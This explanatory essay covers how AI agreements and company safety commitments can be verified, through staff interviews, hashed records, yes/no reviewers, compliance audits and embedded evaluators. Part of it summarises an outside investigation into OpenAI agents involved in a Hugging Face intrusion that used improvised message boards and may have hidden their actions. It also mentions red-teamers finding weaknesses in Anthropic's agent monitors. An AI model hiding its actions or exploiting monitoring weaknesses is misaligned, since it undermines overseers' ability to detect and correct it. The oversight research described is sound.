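*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways countries could check that others are keeping an agreement on AI, one of which is interviewing developers' staff. This method relies on it being hard to get many people to tell the same lie, and leading models usually involve hundreds of people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini credits 1,254. But perhaps only six people would have run the test Dana says the company skipped. Baker and colleagues call the method's reliability unclear because a small group can keep a secret more easily, and they add that fewer people may be involved as AI takes over more of the work.

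If the company picks the interviewees, it can send people who had nothing to do with the test. The investigator should make her own list from the company's published papers, staff members' public profiles and other interviewees, who can name people the company left out. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that each person knows what someone in that job should know, and that the company hasn't named suspiciously few people.

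Baker and colleagues would hold the interviews in a building that the investigator controls, near the company's offices. The company would regularly send relevant staff there for visits of equal length, so managers couldn't tell who had reported a problem. Even so, if only six people knew about the test, a published detail could identify which of Dana's colleagues gave it. The investigator may have to leave that detail out of her report and use it only to decide which record to request.

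An employee may also know facts that contradict a company's declaration without knowing that the company made it. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read the parts of the declaration about their own work on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both the company's representative and the investigator. A tester could then tell the investigator that a date was wrong without revealing the rest of the declaration. Interviewers are poor at spotting liars by watching them, so checking the declaration against what the tester knows is more useful than judging whether the tester seems honest.

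The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives international inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, but it also lets representatives of the inspected country sit in and object to questions they consider irrelevant. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews about AI, to guard against misconduct. That could protect the researcher from a bullying inspector, but it would also let the government hear everything the researcher said.

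In November 2002 the Security Council gave UN weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi officials and scientists in private. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council on March 7, 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, that his inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews. Only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the past week. He said it was hard to rule out undue influence on interviews held inside Iraq, even with no Iraqi official in the room.

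A scientist with nothing to hide might still have wanted an official present, as proof that he hadn't said anything disloyal. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so scientists who had denied that Iraq had any were probably telling the truth. But their denials were weak evidence at the time, because frightened scientists would have said the same thing if Iraq had been hiding weapons. Minders can therefore harm an innocent government too, by making true denials less convincing.

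The same applies if a company's lawyer sits in on the interviews. With the lawyer present, a tester might have a 98% chance of saying the test took place if it did, and a 90% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, so the answer would be almost useless. In a private interview, the chances might be 95% and 50%. The ratio would then be 1.9, so a company that is confident it ran the test should want its lawyer to wait outside.

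Staff can still feel pressure when they speak privately. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that staff may censor themselves because they fear retaliation, want to keep their high pay or think that speaking up won't change anything. They cite a study in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. AI company staff could share a reward too, because a successful release could raise the value of everyone's shares. But the paper also cites evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't mentioned to senior managers.

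In Dana's case, the investigator interviews 40 people for half an hour each, including all six testers. Two testers remember testing an earlier version of the model in February, but nobody remembers a test on March 3. This suggests that nobody may be lying. The manager may have thought the February test was enough, while Dana thought the framework required a new one. But the testers could have forgotten one busy day, so the investigator needs a record.

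### Asking for one record

She asks for the results file from March 3, including the code that identifies the model version. Scher proposes a similar check for AI research, in which companies keep records of important activities and give selected ones to inspectors on request. He expects companies to accept this more readily than resident auditors, but thinks it provides weaker evidence.

If the company hands over a file dated March 3, a cryptographic hash can help rule out the possibility that someone created it last week. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing one digit produces a completely different one. With a modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash or to reconstruct a long document from its hash.

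If the company had sent the file's hash to an outside body on March 3, the investigator could calculate the hash of the file she received and compare the two. A match would show that the file hadn't changed since that day, and the outside body would never have seen its contents. Baker and colleagues would likewise use hashes to confirm that the declaration employees read is the one the company gave to everyone else.

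A matching hash doesn't show that the file was accurate. A tester could have typed in invented results on March 3, and the company could have logged them within the hour. A hash calculated after the dispute has started is also little help, because it can only reveal changes made after that point.

Removing a record is harder if every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, since deleting one would break the chain. But the hashes can't show that someone failed to create a record. If the log has no entry for March 3, the team may have skipped the test or run it without logging it.

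How much the missing entry supports Dana depends on how the company keeps its log. If the testing software automatically records 98% of tests, a missing entry is 50 times as likely when the team skipped the test as when it ran it. An investigator who thought Dana's claim had an even chance of being true should now put it at 98%. If staff fill in the log by hand and remember only 60% of the time, a missing entry is 2.5 times as likely when the team skipped the test, and the probability rises only to 71%. The investigator should therefore ask how many other tests from that spring are missing from the log.

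She can also check the system that allocates chips, which may have a record of the test because running it would have used computing power. A company that wanted to fake the test would have to alter both records consistently.

A signed statement may help if the records are poor. Scher describes a scheme in which at least five employees from different parts of an organisation regularly attest that it is following the rules. He considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheat. In Dana's case, the investigator could ask the manager to sign a statement that the team tested the released version before March 10. Someone who has been repeating a colleague's vague assurance may check the facts before signing.

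### A reviewer who answers yes or no

The results file might contain information about biological weapons that the company shouldn't give to an outside investigator. The two sides could instead agree on a qualified reviewer, who reads the file on the company's premises and reports only whether it meets the requirement. Baker and colleagues describe a range of options, from a single yes-or-no result to unlimited access. Between those extremes, the reviewer might also identify which part of a declaration needs more scrutiny.

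The question should specify the model version and the date. "Did the company test the model before release?" could get a truthful yes because of the February test. A better question is "Do the records show that the team completed the test on the released version before March 10?" The reviewer should also be able to answer "I can't tell", or she may feel obliged to say yes when the file is incomplete.

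Even short answers can reveal secrets if there are enough of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities, so a company may reasonably limit the number of questions. The public also has to trust a reviewer whose reasoning it can't see. The company would find it hard to contest a "no" that she can't explain, which is a good reason to let her name the missing item.

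Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do such reviews, because people could erase the confidential information from a system's memory afterwards. They caution that nobody knows when AI will be reliable enough. An outside investigation in 2026 showed some of the difficulties.

### What METR and Redwood could examine at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outsiders examine much more than one file. METR and Redwood Research published the terms along with their findings.

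| Term | What the investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| Time on the premises | Six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16 |
| Dates they could investigate | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and 1.2 million entries from their main message board |
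| Publication | They could describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search could easily miss agents that had behaved in unexpected ways. The investigators raised concerns about how complete the data was, and on their third visit OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. Being able to return probably helped more than a few extra hours on the first visit would have.

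The investigators also tested whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check was better at catching accidental gaps than a careful attempt to hide something. Dana's investigator could similarly pick computing jobs at random and check whether each has a matching test record.

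The investigators couldn't confirm several things. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They saw only one transcript from before July 6 and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing between June 26 and July 6. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but couldn't rule it out. They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents.

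The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and little time, so they had to let AI agents do much of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

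Citing The New York Times, Blumenthal complained to OpenAI that it had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. The official period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, so the complaint was largely fair. The investigators' conclusions about that week still have much better support than OpenAI's word alone would provide, but they are little evidence of what happened before or afterwards.

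According to one footnote, several staff researchers told the investigators that the models had been using improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators could not check this because May was outside the period OpenAI had set. If Casar got his information about May from this footnote, his letter adds no evidence for the claim.

Counting reports requires the same care. METR and Redwood published one joint report. OpenAI published its own, which drew partly on the joint investigation. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or try to confirm its claims. Where the two reports agree, they may therefore be based on the same work.

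According to The Decoder, METR said a fuller investigation would examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. None of the seven questions at OpenAI went that far.

### Reviews of whether a company follows its own rules

A compliance review, in which an outside body checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, should catch the kind of problem Dana alleges. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from reviewing whether the framework is good enough, so a company could pass by following weak rules. They reported in 2025 that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to compliance reviews.

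A reviewer first has to turn each promise into something she can check. For example, "We test models before release" might become "The team records the identifier of the version it tested" and "A manager compares it with the released version". If the framework doesn't say whether testing an earlier version counts, the reviewer may decide that the February test was sufficient. Dana would then be right that nobody tested the final model, but the company would have complied.

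The result also depends on what the reviewer sees. The cheapest option that Homewood and colleagues describe relies on organisation charts, board minutes, public documents and similar sources. These could confirm that the company has a testing policy, but not whether it followed the policy in March. The most thorough option adds staff interviews, internal messages and system logs, any of which could expose a skipped test.

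Reviewers often check only a sample. If the company released 20 models and the reviewer examines five at random, there is a 75% chance that she won't look at the one Dana's claim is about. Suppose the other 19 releases were fine and the reviewer would certainly notice a skipped test. If the chance that Dana is right was 50% before the review, a clean review would lower it to only 43%. Asking the reviewer to include the March release would make the review far more useful, and wouldn't require telling her who had complained.

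No type of reviewer is ideal. Homewood and colleagues think large accounting firms know how to run a review but know little about advanced AI, while the reverse is true of evaluation groups such as METR. They suggest combining the two. The company usually pays for the review, so a reviewer that wants to keep the client may be too generous, especially if it is a small firm that earns much of its income from that client. A reviewer's concern for its reputation helps counter this only if someone is likely to discover its mistakes.

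In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) proposes a team inside the company that reports to the board instead of to senior management. The team could see more than an outsider and receive concerns from people like Dana. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers could capture it. Its reports could help the board, but wouldn't help the public much unless the board released them.

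Even an outside review may stay secret. Homewood and colleagues list options ranging from no disclosure to a detailed report, and mention that reviews by the nuclear industry's own international association are confidential. Outsiders who hear only that a review took place learn nothing about Dana's claim. A summary would be more useful, particularly if the reviewer wrote it and said whether she had examined the March release.

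### Evaluators who stay

A resident evaluator might notice a missing test before the model came out. Scher's precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They work for the government, so a plant can't choose a friendlier inspector or end the arrangement after a critical report.

The AI companies' promises are weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to accepting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI partly carried out its promise two months later by signing agreements with four outside groups, but the published terms leave it with much more control than a nuclear plant has over its inspectors.

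If Dana worked at OpenAI, an embedded researcher from Apollo couldn't publish Dana's account on her word alone. A researcher from Transluce could ask OpenAI for the results file and, if it refused, tell the public. Outsiders would then know which record was missing.

Companies sometimes let outsiders find real problems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The Straits Times reported that outside evaluators had found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system during a pilot review. But a company has much more reason to welcome a report of a weakness it can fix than to help someone prove that it has already broken a promise.

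Refusing payment helps to keep evaluators independent, but not fully. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it needs companies to keep inviting it back. METR and Redwood said that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. That admission is unusually honest, and readers should allow for a somewhat gentler tone than a government inspector might have used for the same evidence.

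Control over publication seems a bigger problem than money. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of how dangerous its gpt-oss model could become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and METR had to submit its public account for approval. Similar terms applied to METR's evaluation of GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had removed, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said the removals hadn't affected the conclusions, and that such a review was reasonable for a document that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

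Sato's explanation is reasonable for those evaluations, but approval rights could distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. If outsiders complete ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block two of the critical ones, the public will see eight reviews and think that only a quarter found serious problems, when in fact 40% did. Evaluators could make this distortion harder by announcing each review, its questions and its expected completion date before they start. A journalist who had heard Dana's claim could then ask what had happened to the report on the March release.
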